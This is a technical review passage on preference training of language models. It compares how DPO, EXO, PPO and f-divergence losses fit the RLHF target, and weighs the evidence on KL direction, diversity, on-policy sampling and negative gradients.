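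The paper cites *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that language models do fall short of the target policy. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, writes one token at a time and must compute a probability for each next token. An energy-based model scores a complete string and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The target policy is energy-based. For a complete response y, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is easy to compute, but the probability of the first token depends on a sum over every possible continuation.

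Lin and colleagues use a language built from logic puzzles to prove that this difference matters. Each string is a formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. Checking a complete string is easy. But the exact probability of the next symbol after a formula shows whether any solution starts with "true", so a model that could compute it could solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, NP ⊄ P/poly, an autoregressive model can do this for strings of every length only if its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in that length, no matter how much data or computation is used to train it.

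Ji and colleagues cite this work by Lin and colleagues as showing that autoregressive models cannot match every energy-based model's support (the set of strings with positive probability) or its ranking of strings. The result about support does not apply to the target policy. When rewards are finite, exp(r/β) is never zero, so the target gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, which is itself autoregressive. The misranked pairs that Lin and colleagues construct each include a string with zero probability under their target. Another of their theorems rules out approximating next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. But when rewards span a fixed range R, the reference policy's next-token probabilities are already within a factor of exp(R/β) of the target's.

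That factor can be enormous, so the theoretical escape is of limited use. The remaining shortfall depends on β. For example, suppose a formula with 30 variables has a single solution among about a billion assignments, the reference policy gives every assignment equal probability, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the target policy multiplies the solution's odds by about 22,000, but its probability is still only 0.00002. A model that cannot solve the formula can match that target almost perfectly by guessing uniformly. At β = 0.01, the target gives the solution nearly all the probability, and the same model is far from matching it. Yet if the model cannot distinguish the correct assignment from the others, forward and reverse KL both lead to uniform guessing. The direction of the KL can therefore make no difference even when a policy cannot represent its target.

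The direction of the KL can matter when a model cannot distinguish prompts that have different right answers. Suppose A is right for 60% of these prompts and B for the rest, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, β = 0.01 and τ = 1, the best forward-KL policy answers A 60% of the time and is right on 52% of prompts. The best reverse-KL policy almost always answers A and is right on 60%. Ji and colleagues have this kind of disadvantage in mind, and ordinary uncertainty is enough to cause it. But DPO's setting, τ = 0.01 and λ = 1, removes it. The best forward-KL fit of the tempered policy then gives A odds of more than 100 million to one, so DPO would also be right on 60% of prompts.

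Other work has extended the impossibility results. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state the product of two large random primes and then list the factors. A program can easily write such documents by picking the primes first. An autoregressive model has to write the product first and then factor it, so if factoring is hard, its distribution over long documents differs from the true one by a statistical distance of at least 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) studies language models filtered by a yes-or-no rule, which corresponds to an infinitely negative reward for breaking the rule. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the same support as some of these filtered models. The paper also reports that autoregressive models seem hard to fit to filtered targets even in quite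 simple cases. This is more relevant to ordinary training than a puzzle designed to be hard, though a model that is hard to train may still have weights that fit the target.

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove that every energy-based model over responses of limited length has an exact autoregressive equivalent. In that equivalent, each next token's score equals its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow, which is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all continuations. They also prove a bound for autoregressive models whose scores are only approximate. For responses of at most T tokens, the KL divergence from the energy-based model, in either direction, is at most 2T times the largest error in any token's score. For any fixed energy-based model, some transformer, the standard network behind language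 models, makes that error as small as desired.

This is consistent with the work of Lin and colleagues, who ask how fast a model must grow as strings get longer, because the transformer in the newer result may have to be impractically large. Computing the equivalent scores explicitly takes time exponential in the length of the response. To guarantee a divergence of 0.02 for responses of 1,000 tokens, the bound requires every score in every context to be accurate to within 0.00001. In experiments with tiny vocabularies and short strings, Blondel and colleagues trained models of both kinds, which reached the same minimum loss with similar loss curves. Their theory leaves out the difficulty of finding good weights, and they suggest that this difficulty and approximation error account for failures usually blamed on next-token prediction.

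Lin and colleagues also prove that an autoregressive model can escape their limits on support by writing hidden text before the visible answer, as current reasoning models do. Hidden text after the answer adds no power. They leave open whether the limits affect most easily checked languages or only specially constructed ones. Together, these results make an exact match to every possible target implausible, but none of them measures how far a large model falls short of the targets in preference training, or shows that the shortfall forces a choice between covering modes and picking one.

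### The sentiment experiment

Ji and colleagues tested their account on the film-review task used by Rafailov and colleagues. The policy was GPT-2 large, and the true reward was the log odds that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment. They plotted reward against KL(π ‖ π₀) for successive checkpoints, using 512 review openings and four completions of each.

When both were trained on pairs, EXO achieved much more reward than DPO at the same divergence. With a learned reward model, EXO's curve began to settle as K rose from 4 to 8. Generalized DPO improved on ordinary DPO at K = 4 but got worse at K = 8. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to forward KL, which the loss approaches as K grows.

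The decline fits that explanation, but the improvement before it is harder to interpret. Moving from pairs to four scored responses also introduced soft labels and a learned reward model, and lowered the total β from 0.1 to 0.01. Only the step from four to eight responses changes K alone, and two values are too few to establish a trend.

A second set of plots shows the policies themselves. For one opening, Ji and colleagues drew 256 completions from the fine-tuned model and sorted them by their probability under it. They estimated how much each trained policy raised or lowered the density along that range, compared with the target policy. EXO closely matched the target on completions that were likely under the fine-tuned model, while DPO put too much probability on unlikely ones. The same pattern appeared for six more openings.

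These plots are the most direct evidence in the paper about the shape of the learned distributions. They sort responses by probability under the reference policy, so two very different completions can appear next to each other, and a peak is not necessarily a mode of the target policy. The plotted policies were also trained on pairs (K = 2), where the limit theorem gives no guarantee. A mode-covering fit would put excess probability on unlikely text, but a loss that constrains only the difference between two responses might do so too.

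### Summaries and dialogue

For tests with human preferences, the policy and reward model both started from Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model and with the preferred responses in the data set. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. Best-of-128 draws 128 samples from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

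| Method | Trained on | TL;DR, against fine-tuned model | TL;DR, against preferred response | HH, against fine-tuned model | HH, against preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO | Pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| Generalized DPO | Reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
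| Best-of-128 | No further training | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

The comparison between generalized DPO and EXO with a reward model comes closest to isolating the effect of KL direction. Both methods used four responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, with the same τ, λ, learning rate and batch size. EXO's win rate against the fine-tuned model was 18.5 points higher than DPO's on TL;DR and 8 points higher on HH. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per test, each in both orders to offset position bias. If the verdicts are independent, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The lead on TL;DR is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the lead on HH could be noise.

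KL direction alone does not predict the ranking of all three methods. On HH, generalized DPO beat the fine-tuned model 75.5% of the time and PPO 66.5%, although PPO has the supposedly better direction. That gap could be chance, but judging by the reward model on 512 prompts gives the same order: 85.6% for EXO, 79.9% for generalized DPO and 75.0% for PPO. PPO and EXO both minimize reverse KL, yet they differ by 17 points in GPT-4's verdicts on HH, more than twice the gap between EXO and generalized DPO. PPO's weaker result must therefore have another cause, possibly its tuning. Ji and colleagues searched over ten PPO configurations on the human preference tasks and note how sensitive PPO is to them.

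The methods also had different targets. β was 0.1 for PPO and 0.5 for DPO trained on pairs, while τλ was 0.05 for EXO and generalized DPO with a reward model. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7 in the target for DPO trained on pairs, by 22,000 in PPO's and by almost 500 million in generalized DPO's. DPO's 57% on TL;DR may therefore partly reflect a target that stays close to the fine-tuned model. The shared settings also favoured EXO, because Ji and colleagues justified them with a search over EXO's results on the dialogue task.

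One of their own checks shows how much such settings can matter. When they kept τλ at 0.05 and changed only the split between τ and λ, EXO's win rate against the fine-tuned model on HH ranged from 76.5% to 83.5%, a spread nearly as large as its 8-point lead over generalized DPO. The lowest figure came at τ = 1, the only setting where EXO's limit is the reverse KL that PPO minimizes. With 100 prompts this spread may be chance too, but the result is no evidence that EXO does better when it matches RLHF's objective more exactly.

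EXO also performed best on a larger instruction-following task, with a 6-billion-parameter model and 83,000 human-labelled pairs. It beat the closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and by 5% according to human raters.

In these experiments, EXO and DPO trained only on responses collected in advance, while PPO sampled new ones during training. EXO's advantage over generalized DPO is therefore a difference between two offline losses. Its advantage over PPO shows that a reverse-KL loss on offline responses can beat one PPO setup, but it does not explain why PPO beats DPO in other studies.

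## What happens when only the divergence is changed

A fair test of the direction hypothesis is to train two models on the same responses, using losses that differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. Ji and colleagues' comparison of DPO with EXO comes close. For ordinary preference pairs, both losses are simple enough to compare by hand, which shows how reversing the direction changes each update.

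### Two responses

Take one preference pair with margin m, and let p = σ(m) be the policy's share for the preferred response. The smoothed label gives that response a share of 1 − ε. Up to a constant, the forward KL between the two sets of shares is

F(m) = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p),

and the reverse KL, which is EXO's loss for pairs, is

R(m) = p log( p/(1 − ε) ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/ε ).

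The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), and log(p/(1 − p)) is m itself. The chain rule then gives the slopes

F′(m) = p − (1 − ε),

R′(m) = p(1 − p)(m − m*), where m* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

Both slopes are zero at the same margin, m*, which is 6.9 when ε = 0.001. Each loss's gradient with respect to the network's weights is its slope times β(∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)), which is the same vector for both losses. This vector raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one with equal coefficients, so the direction of the KL changes only how much each pair counts, not the balance between raising and lowering within a pair.

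The table gives the slopes for ε = 0.001. The last two columns divide each slope by its value at a margin of zero.

| Margin | Forward KL slope | Reverse KL slope | Forward, relative weight | Reverse, relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1.00 | −0.03 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| −3 | −0.95 | −0.45 | 1.91 | 0.26 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The relative weights matter more than the raw slopes because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels any uniform difference in scale. Every margin starts at zero, so the two losses produce almost the same updates at first, and the updates grow different only as the margins spread out.

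Once they do, the difference lies mostly in the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. At a margin of −3, forward KL gives a pair nearly twice the weight of an undecided one, while reverse KL gives it about a quarter. At −6, reverse KL gives a pair almost no weight. This low weight protects the policy from bad data if most of these pairs are mislabeled, but hinders learning if they are simply difficult. Neither effect has much to do with whether the divergence is mode-covering or mode-seeking.

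The reweighting also affects where training settles when labels conflict. Suppose a share ρ of labellers prefers response a to response b. Averaged over the labels, the forward KL loss is lowest when p is almost exactly ρ, as Bradley–Terry requires. The reverse KL loss is lowest at a margin of (2ρ − 1)m*. With 80% agreement, the forward margin is 1.4 and the reverse margin is 4.1, so the reverse KL policy behaves as if 98% of labellers agreed. IPO's margin has the same form, settling at (2ρ − 1)/2.

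Reversing the KL on pairs therefore makes the target sharper at the same β. For closely contested pairs, DPO would need a β about 3.5 times smaller to move the log ratios as far. Comparing win rates at equal β mixes the effect of the sharper target with any effect of direction. The sharper target cannot by itself explain the film-review results, because Ji and colleagues compared EXO and DPO at equal distance from the reference policy.

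DPO does not smooth its loss, so the slope is p − 1. At a margin of 3, this differs from the slope of the smoothed loss by only 2%. The difference becomes large near a margin of 7, where the smoothed loss stops decreasing as the margin grows but DPO's loss keeps decreasing.

### The limit removes DPO's negative gradient

With pairs, both losses push down on the rejected response. With many responses they no longer do so equally. The gradient of the generalized DPO loss over K responses is

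∇L_gDPO = −τ E[ Σ_i s(i) ∇log π(y_i) − Σ_i p(i) ∇log π(y_i) ].

The first sum raises responses in proportion to their reward shares. The second sum, which comes from the denominator of the policy's shares, lowers responses in proportion to the policy's shares. For DPO, τ is β. Now set β = 1 and let K grow without limit, the case in which the loss becomes the forward KL between the target and the trained policy itself. The share p(i) approaches π(y_i)/(Kπ₀(y_i)), and the responses come from π₀, so the expected second sum approaches

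Σ_y π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y)) × ∇log π(y) = Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first sum remains, which is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on responses from the target. Other responses still lose probability because probabilities must add up to 1, but no term in the expected gradient acts on them directly. The forward-KL theorem therefore describes DPO in the case where DPO's explicit negative gradient has vanished.

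Neither condition holds in ordinary use. With β below 1, the second sum averages over the tempered policy and is generally not zero. With K = 2, DPO lowers the probability of one particular rejected response. The first step is an exception if the pairs come from the reference policy. The policy and reference are then identical, the average of ∇log π over both responses is zero, and DPO's expected update is proportional to that of fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. This no longer holds once the policy changes, and the gradients may not average to zero over a small data set used repeatedly.

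Reverse KL keeps its negative gradient in the limit. Its gradient is

∇KL(π ‖ q) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)) ∇log π(y),

and training steps go against it, which pushes down on responses that are more likely under the policy than under the target. With many responses, then, replacing forward KL with reverse KL also introduces an explicit negative gradient, and a better score could come from either change. With pairs the negative gradient is the same for both, but the theorem no longer applies.

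### Other divergences between policy and target

Forward and reverse KL are two members of a larger family, the f-divergences. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between the policy and the target is

D_f = Σ_y q(y) f( π(y)/q(y) ).

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. The family also contains the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two, and the α-divergences, which range continuously from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

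Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, built a loss for every member of the family by comparing the same shares as Ji and colleagues. For a pair, its slope is

p(1 − p) × [ f′(p/(1 − ε)) − f′((1 − p)/ε) ].

As in DPO, the weight multiplies a vector that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the minimum for a single consistent label is at m*. Every member of the family therefore differs from DPO only in how it weights pairs.

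Han and colleagues first varied α while training Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogue pairs. The win rate changed smoothly from roughly EXO's level near α = 0 to roughly DPO's near α = 1, with the best result at α = 0.1. That setting beat the fine-tuned starting model in 80.5% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 58.0% for DPO. The pairwise runs used ε = 0.001, so a lack of smoothing probably doesn't explain DPO's low score. Because the responses stayed the same, the sweep supports the view that the divergence matters on this task, but it does not separate the effect of the direction from that of the sharper target that comes with it.

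The smaller differences in the same experiments are less reliable. At α = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −3 has a relative weight of 0.29, close to the 0.26 of reverse KL, yet the reported win rate was 7.5 points higher than EXO's 73.0%. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, and Han and colleagues copied the EXO and DPO results from the earlier paper, so chance or a difference in settings could easily produce a gap of that size. Han and colleagues also list a win rate of 84.5% for EXO with a reward model on TL;DR, where Ji and colleagues reported 88.5%. The 87.5% that Han and colleagues report for their own method is above the EXO figure they list but below the one Ji and colleagues reported.

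On newer models, the best divergence was close to the opposite end of the range. Han and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models. They also replaced the implicit reward with that of SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. After tuning, they chose α = 0.99 in three of the four setups and 0.925 in the fourth. At ε = 0.001 and margins of −3, 0 and 3, the slopes for α = 0.99 are within about 2% of those for forward KL.

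These tuned losses scored 0.6 to 2.2 points above SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for response length, and 4.8 points above it on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark with one of the Llama models. SimPO's loss is the unsmoothed α = 1 case, and its scores came from a different paper. A 2% change in slope is a poor explanation for a gain of nearly 5 points. The chosen α is better evidence than the scores, because tuning on these models should have led toward α = 0 if reverse KL were the better direction in general.

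### A forward-KL fit to online responses

The direction can also change while the model trains on its own responses. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, tried this with Qwen2-7B. Their objective has two KL penalties, one toward the reference policy π₀ and one toward π_t, the version of the policy that wrote the current batch. Its optimum has a closed form,

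π₀(y)^w × π_t(y)^(1−w) × exp(A(y)/β) / Z,

where A is the advantage and w sets the balance between the penalties. He and colleagues fit the policy to this optimum in two ways. Dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR) minimizes the forward KL. In practice it fine-tunes the policy on its own samples, giving each the weight (π₀/π_t)^w × exp(A/β). All the weights are positive, so DAR has no explicit negative gradient. The alternative, DAO, pursues the same objective by policy gradient and so minimizes the reverse KL to the same optimum.

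He and colleagues compared DAR with DAO on summarization and helpful dialogue. DAR reached the higher reward on both tasks, while DAO's reward collapsed during training. Across three tasks, DAR's responses beat those of the starting model 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO.

These results are evidence against the idea that online training works because of reverse KL, with two reservations. DAO ran without the cap of 20 that DAR places on its weights, so its collapse may be due to unstable optimization. The cap also moves DAR away from an exact forward-KL fit. He et al. rescale advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and set β to 0.05, so a response reaches the cap when its advantage is only 0.15, ignoring the factor for the reference policy. DAR therefore works much like selecting the better responses and fine-tuning on them.

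### The same names for different comparisons

These papers sometimes use opposite names for the same KL divergence. Han and colleagues call DPO a reverse-KL method and EXO a forward-KL one, while Ji and colleagues do the opposite. Han and colleagues explain in a footnote that they write the policy first and the target second, to match the notation for f-divergences, and name the divergences accordingly.

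Other papers use "forward" and "reverse" for different pairs of distributions. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies the penalty between the policy and the reference policy. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) describes DPO's objective as mode-seeking because of that penalty. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "forward" for the divergence that reinforcement learning minimizes.

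| Work | What it compares | Formula | Name in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Policy and target, as DPO fits them | KL(q ‖ π) | Forward KL |
| Han and colleagues | Policy and target, as DPO fits them | KL(q ‖ π) | Reverse KL |
| *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* | Policy and target | KL(π ‖ q) | Forward KL |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy and reference policy | KL(π ‖ π₀) | Reverse KL |
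| Omura and colleagues | Policy and reference policy | KL(π ‖ π₀) | Reverse KL |
| He and colleagues | New policy and current policy | KL(π ‖ π_t) | Forward KL in the main text, reverse KL in an appendix |

*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* also uses an example to show why the penalty and the fit are separate choices. The target q gives three actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, and the only available policies are A, with 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and B, with 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. A forward fit minimizes KL(q ‖ π), which is 1.17 for A and 1.50 for B, so it selects A. KL(π ‖ q) is 1.71 for A and 0.97 for B. With the standard penalty, a policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is β KL(π ‖ q), so B is better, and A's shortfall is 0.74β larger. This is the theoretical argument for matching the fit to the penalty, and it depends on both policies being far from the target.

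### Changing the penalty in DPO and PPO

Wang and colleagues kept DPO's logistic loss and replaced its KL penalty with other f-divergences between the policy and the reference policy. The difficulty is to keep Z, or something equally hard to compute, out of the loss. At the optimum, each reward satisfies

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ − κ(y),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and κ(y) keeps π(y) from going below zero. If f′ is undefined at zero, the optimum gives every response some probability, so the second constraint never binds and κ(y) is zero. The constant λ is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels within a pair. The proof covers the KL divergence in both directions and Jensen–Shannon, among others, and excludes total variation and chi-squared.

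When only the divergence is changed, the implicit reward becomes β f′(π/π₀). For the standard penalty, this is DPO's usual β log(π/π₀), up to a constant. For the swapped penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), it is −βπ₀/π. The update then pushes on each response in proportion to π₀/π, which never happens when the fit is reversed. If the preferred response has become twice as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one half as likely, the update pushes the rejected response down four times as strongly as it pushes the preferred one up. The preferred response can also add at most β to the margin, however likely it becomes, so any further growth has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

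Wang and colleagues report that choosing a divergence penalty involves a trade-off between reward and the diversity of responses. Changing the penalty changes the target, so this trade-off is not evidence of how DPO approaches a fixed target.

He et al. tested the direction of a different penalty, the one that keeps the new policy close to the current one. They trained Qwen2-7B on helpful dialogue with two versions of PPO. Dual-PPO penalizes KL(π ‖ π_t), and Dual-Mix-PPO penalizes KL(π_t ‖ π). Both also penalize KL(π ‖ π₀) and train on their own responses. Over three runs each, Dual-Mix-PPO learned more steadily but ended with a lower reward than Dual-PPO. They conclude that the mode-covering penalty in Dual-Mix-PPO restricts exploration too much.

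That reading is doubtful because π and π_t are successive versions of one policy, close enough that the two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal. Another possible cause is the implementation. Both versions subtract the penalty from the reward of each response. In Dual-PPO, the penalty for a response that has become 1.2 times as likely is log 1.2, or 0.18, before scaling. The appendix gives the corresponding term in Dual-Mix-PPO as (π_t/π) log(π_t/π), which is −0.15 for the same response, so subtracting it rewards the policy for having moved.

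The average of this term equals KL(π_t ‖ π). But a policy gradient treats the term as a fixed reward, so the update has the wrong sign close to π_t. If the code follows the printed formula, it did not apply the intended penalty. The steadier curves are hard to reconcile with such an error, so the code may differ from the formula.

Estimating a KL penalty from samples has also caused problems in other work. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have accidentally estimated the penalty with its direction swapped. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that two common estimators gave different results, especially for the swapped penalty.

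### How the target shapes diversity

If neither direction of the KL divergence determines how varied a model's responses are, the shape of the target distribution may matter more. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it does, starting with a simple simulation. When they fitted a bell curve to a target with two peaks, they saw the usual contrast, with reverse KL seeking one peak and forward KL covering both. When they instead fitted a distribution with a separate probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks.

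The next question is whether the target has several peaks at all. Two responses are equally likely under the standard target when

r(b) − r(a) = β × ( log π₀(a) − log π₀(b) ).

In one example, response a has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, while response b has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.13. A higher β favours a because the reference policy makes it more likely, and a lower β favours b because its reward is higher. Lowering β from 0.15 to 0.10 therefore changes the more likely response from a to b, without changing the direction of the KL penalty.

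Swapping the penalty affects how much probability poor responses keep. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly half the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The standard target gives wrong answers a probability of 0.005%, while the swapped one gives them 4.8%. When rewards span a range R, every response keeps at least β/(R + β) of its reference probability under the swapped target. This provides a kind of coverage, but it preserves errors along with rare good answers. Both targets keep the reference policy's odds among equally good answers, so the targets alone do not explain the variety of solutions that *The Choice of Divergence* found with the swapped penalty.

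GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the standard setup, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Here too the target distribution doesn't fully explain the collapse, because it keeps the original odds and so includes both numbers, with 1 still more likely. But a weak penalty allows the collapse. If the base model chose 2 a tenth of the time, always answering 2 would incur a penalty of only 0.0023 at β = 0.001, against a reward of 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

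Changing the target improved diversity under either penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the base reward of each good response y with that of z, the good response that the reference policy π₀ favours most, and added a bonus of β × (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)). The bonus cancels π₀(y) in the formula for the target, so all good responses become equally likely under the target. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often while still earning nearly the full reward.

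The results were less clear for open-ended questions. After ordinary training with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online method that uses a prompt's other samples as the baseline, Qwen3-1.7B gave 3.88 distinct kinds of answer on average. The new rewards raised this to 4.14 with the standard penalty and 4.62 with the swapped one. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference between the two penalties could be chance, and so could the increase from 3.88 to 4.14.

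Omura and colleagues showed that reshaping the target also works within DPO. They split the penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) into an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which keeps the policy on responses that the reference policy finds likely. They multiplied the entropy term by a factor c. The optimum becomes proportional to q(y)^(1/c), where q is the ordinary target, so it is sharper than q when c is below 1 and flatter when c is above 1.

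With Mistral-7B, the entropy of DPO's responses was 1.32. Setting c to 0.8 lowered it to 0.98, and setting c to 1.2 raised it to 1.72. Mild sharpening, with c at 0.95, also raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 28.8% to 30.7%. The logistic fit to preference pairs was the same in every run.

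## On-policy sampling and negative gradients tested separately

Even with the KL divergence reversed, DPO and PPO still differ in other ways, including whose responses they train on and which responses they make less likely. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the source of the responses and the use of a negative gradient separately. On-policy sampling and a negative gradient each made a clear difference when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, and combining them worked best.

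They explain both on-policy sampling and negative gradients as forms of mode-seeking. That makes DPO mode-seeking, like PPO, whereas Ji and colleagues class only PPO as mode-seeking.

### A grid of training methods

The simplest methods in the comparison only raise probabilities. Supervised training on preferred responses fine-tunes the model on the better half of each pair and ignores the other half. Best-of-N takes N responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on every response but gives better ones more weight:

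L_RWR = −E[ exp(r(y)/β) log π(y) ].

Best-of-N and RWR can run offline, on responses collected once, or online, on new responses from the current policy.

| Method | On-policy sampling | More than one update per sample | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online best-of-N, online RWR | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO, IPO | No | Not applicable | Yes |
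| Offline best-of-N, offline RWR | No | Not applicable | No |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | No | Not applicable | No |

The grid also suggests adding on-policy sampling to DPO, as iterative and online DPO do. Tajwar and colleagues call their version on-policy DPO and use a reward model to rank the policy's responses.

The last column is less meaningful for online methods than for offline ones. ∇log π(y) averages to zero over a policy's own responses, so subtracting a constant from every reward can turn positive coefficients negative while changing only the noise in the update, not its average. Online RWR has no negative coefficients, but its average update is the gradient of E_π[exp(r/β)], so it is a policy gradient method with a rescaled reward. PPO and online RWR therefore differ in reward scale and noise as well as in the sign of the coefficients. ∇log π(y) generally doesn't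 average to zero over offline data, so a negative term there changes the average update.

### Fresh and stale responses

Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy sampling by varying how old the training responses were. The policy generates B responses, is trained on them in small batches of fixed size, and then generates B more. In the PPO runs, each update used 64 responses. At B = 64, every update uses responses from the current policy, while at B = 256, the last of the four updates uses responses that are three updates old. The loss, the reward model and the number of responses per update stay the same.

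This change resembles Ivison and colleagues' attempt to speed up PPO. It differs from the larger batches that helped PPO in the experiments of Xu, Fu and colleagues, where each update averaged over more responses.

The first tests used a bandit problem, in which the model makes a choice, receives a reward and starts again. A response was a string of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the policy was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. Each token a scored exp(−((a − c)/10)²), where c is the number of the best token, and the response's reward was the average score of its tokens. The reference policy was based on a distribution centred on token 15. The best token was 70 in one version, where token 15 scored almost zero, and 20 in the other, where token 15 scored 0.78.

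With the same total number of responses, online best-of-N learned faster and reached a higher reward when it sampled small batches often. Training on stale responses did much more harm when the best token was 70 than when it was 20.

The researchers followed the same plan in three language-model tasks, using response length as the true reward so that they could track it exactly. The reward model still had to learn this reward from preference pairs.

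- **Min Length** rewards the shortest response. Short responses are unlikely under the reference policy.
- **Mode Length** rewards responses close to 203, the average length in the data, which the reference policy already tends to produce.
- **Skew Length** also rewards the shortest response, but 95% of the responses in its preference data are cut to lengths drawn from a distribution that favours short ones. The data therefore look unlike the reference policy's output.

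On Min Length, PPO shortened its responses faster with B at 64 or 128 than at 192 or 256. The gaps in learned reward between values of B were wider on Skew Length. Changing B made almost no difference on Mode Length. REINFORCE and online RWR showed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs.

Tajwar and colleagues then used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, with Pythia-1.4B as the policy. The reference policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a separate "gold" reward model, standing in for human judgement, selected the better one. Both online RWR and REINFORCE achieved lower gold reward as B grew.

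These results isolate the effect of on-policy sampling better than most, because only the age of the responses changed. But the range of ages was narrow. Responses that are three updates old are still close to the current policy, whereas a DPO data set can come from other models.

Responses also become more off-policy when the model trains on them repeatedly. With T passes over each batch, PPO did about as well on Min Length at T = 8 as at T = 1. Best-of-N improved from T = 1 to T = 2 and got worse with many more passes. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping. Best-of-N has no clipping, so each extra pass pulls the policy back toward the version that generated the batch. In the bandit, T had an irregular effect on RWR, which learned faster at T = 5 than at T = 2 and faster at T = 10 than at T = 7.

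### A negative gradient without new samples

The most direct test of the negative gradient added one term to offline best-of-N. For each prompt in the bandit problem, the reference policy wrote 10 responses. The usual loss raises the probability of the best one, and the new term lowers that of the other nine:

L = −log π(y_best) + Σ_j log π(y_j), where j runs over the other responses.

The logarithm has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling as a response becomes less likely. Tajwar and colleagues therefore stopped training the model to lower a response's probability once that probability fell below a threshold.

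With the extra term, best-of-N did much better on both versions of the bandit and closed the gap to IPO. The responses and the choice of the best one were the same with and without the term, so on-policy sampling cannot explain the gain. But plain best-of-N uses the other nine responses only to pick a winner, while the new loss trains on all ten and makes larger updates. The result shows that lowering the probability of the losing responses helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the negative gradient from the effect of using more of the data.

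Offline IPO also beat offline RWR, but by a smaller margin when the best token was 20, which was the easier reward. In a simpler version of the experiment with one-token responses, plain best-of-N did better than IPO on that reward. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of good responses is enough when there are so few possible responses.

In the language-model tests, DPO replaced IPO, and the main comparison was supervised training on preferred responses. DPO produced much shorter responses than supervised training on Min Length and Skew Length. The two methods were about equal on Mode Length.

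DPO also gained more gold reward on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback experiments used the study's largest policy, Mistral-7B, which was first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 responses. A 13-billion-parameter reward model did the scoring. These experiments compared only offline methods, so they suggest that the negative gradient helps at that scale but do not test on-policy sampling.

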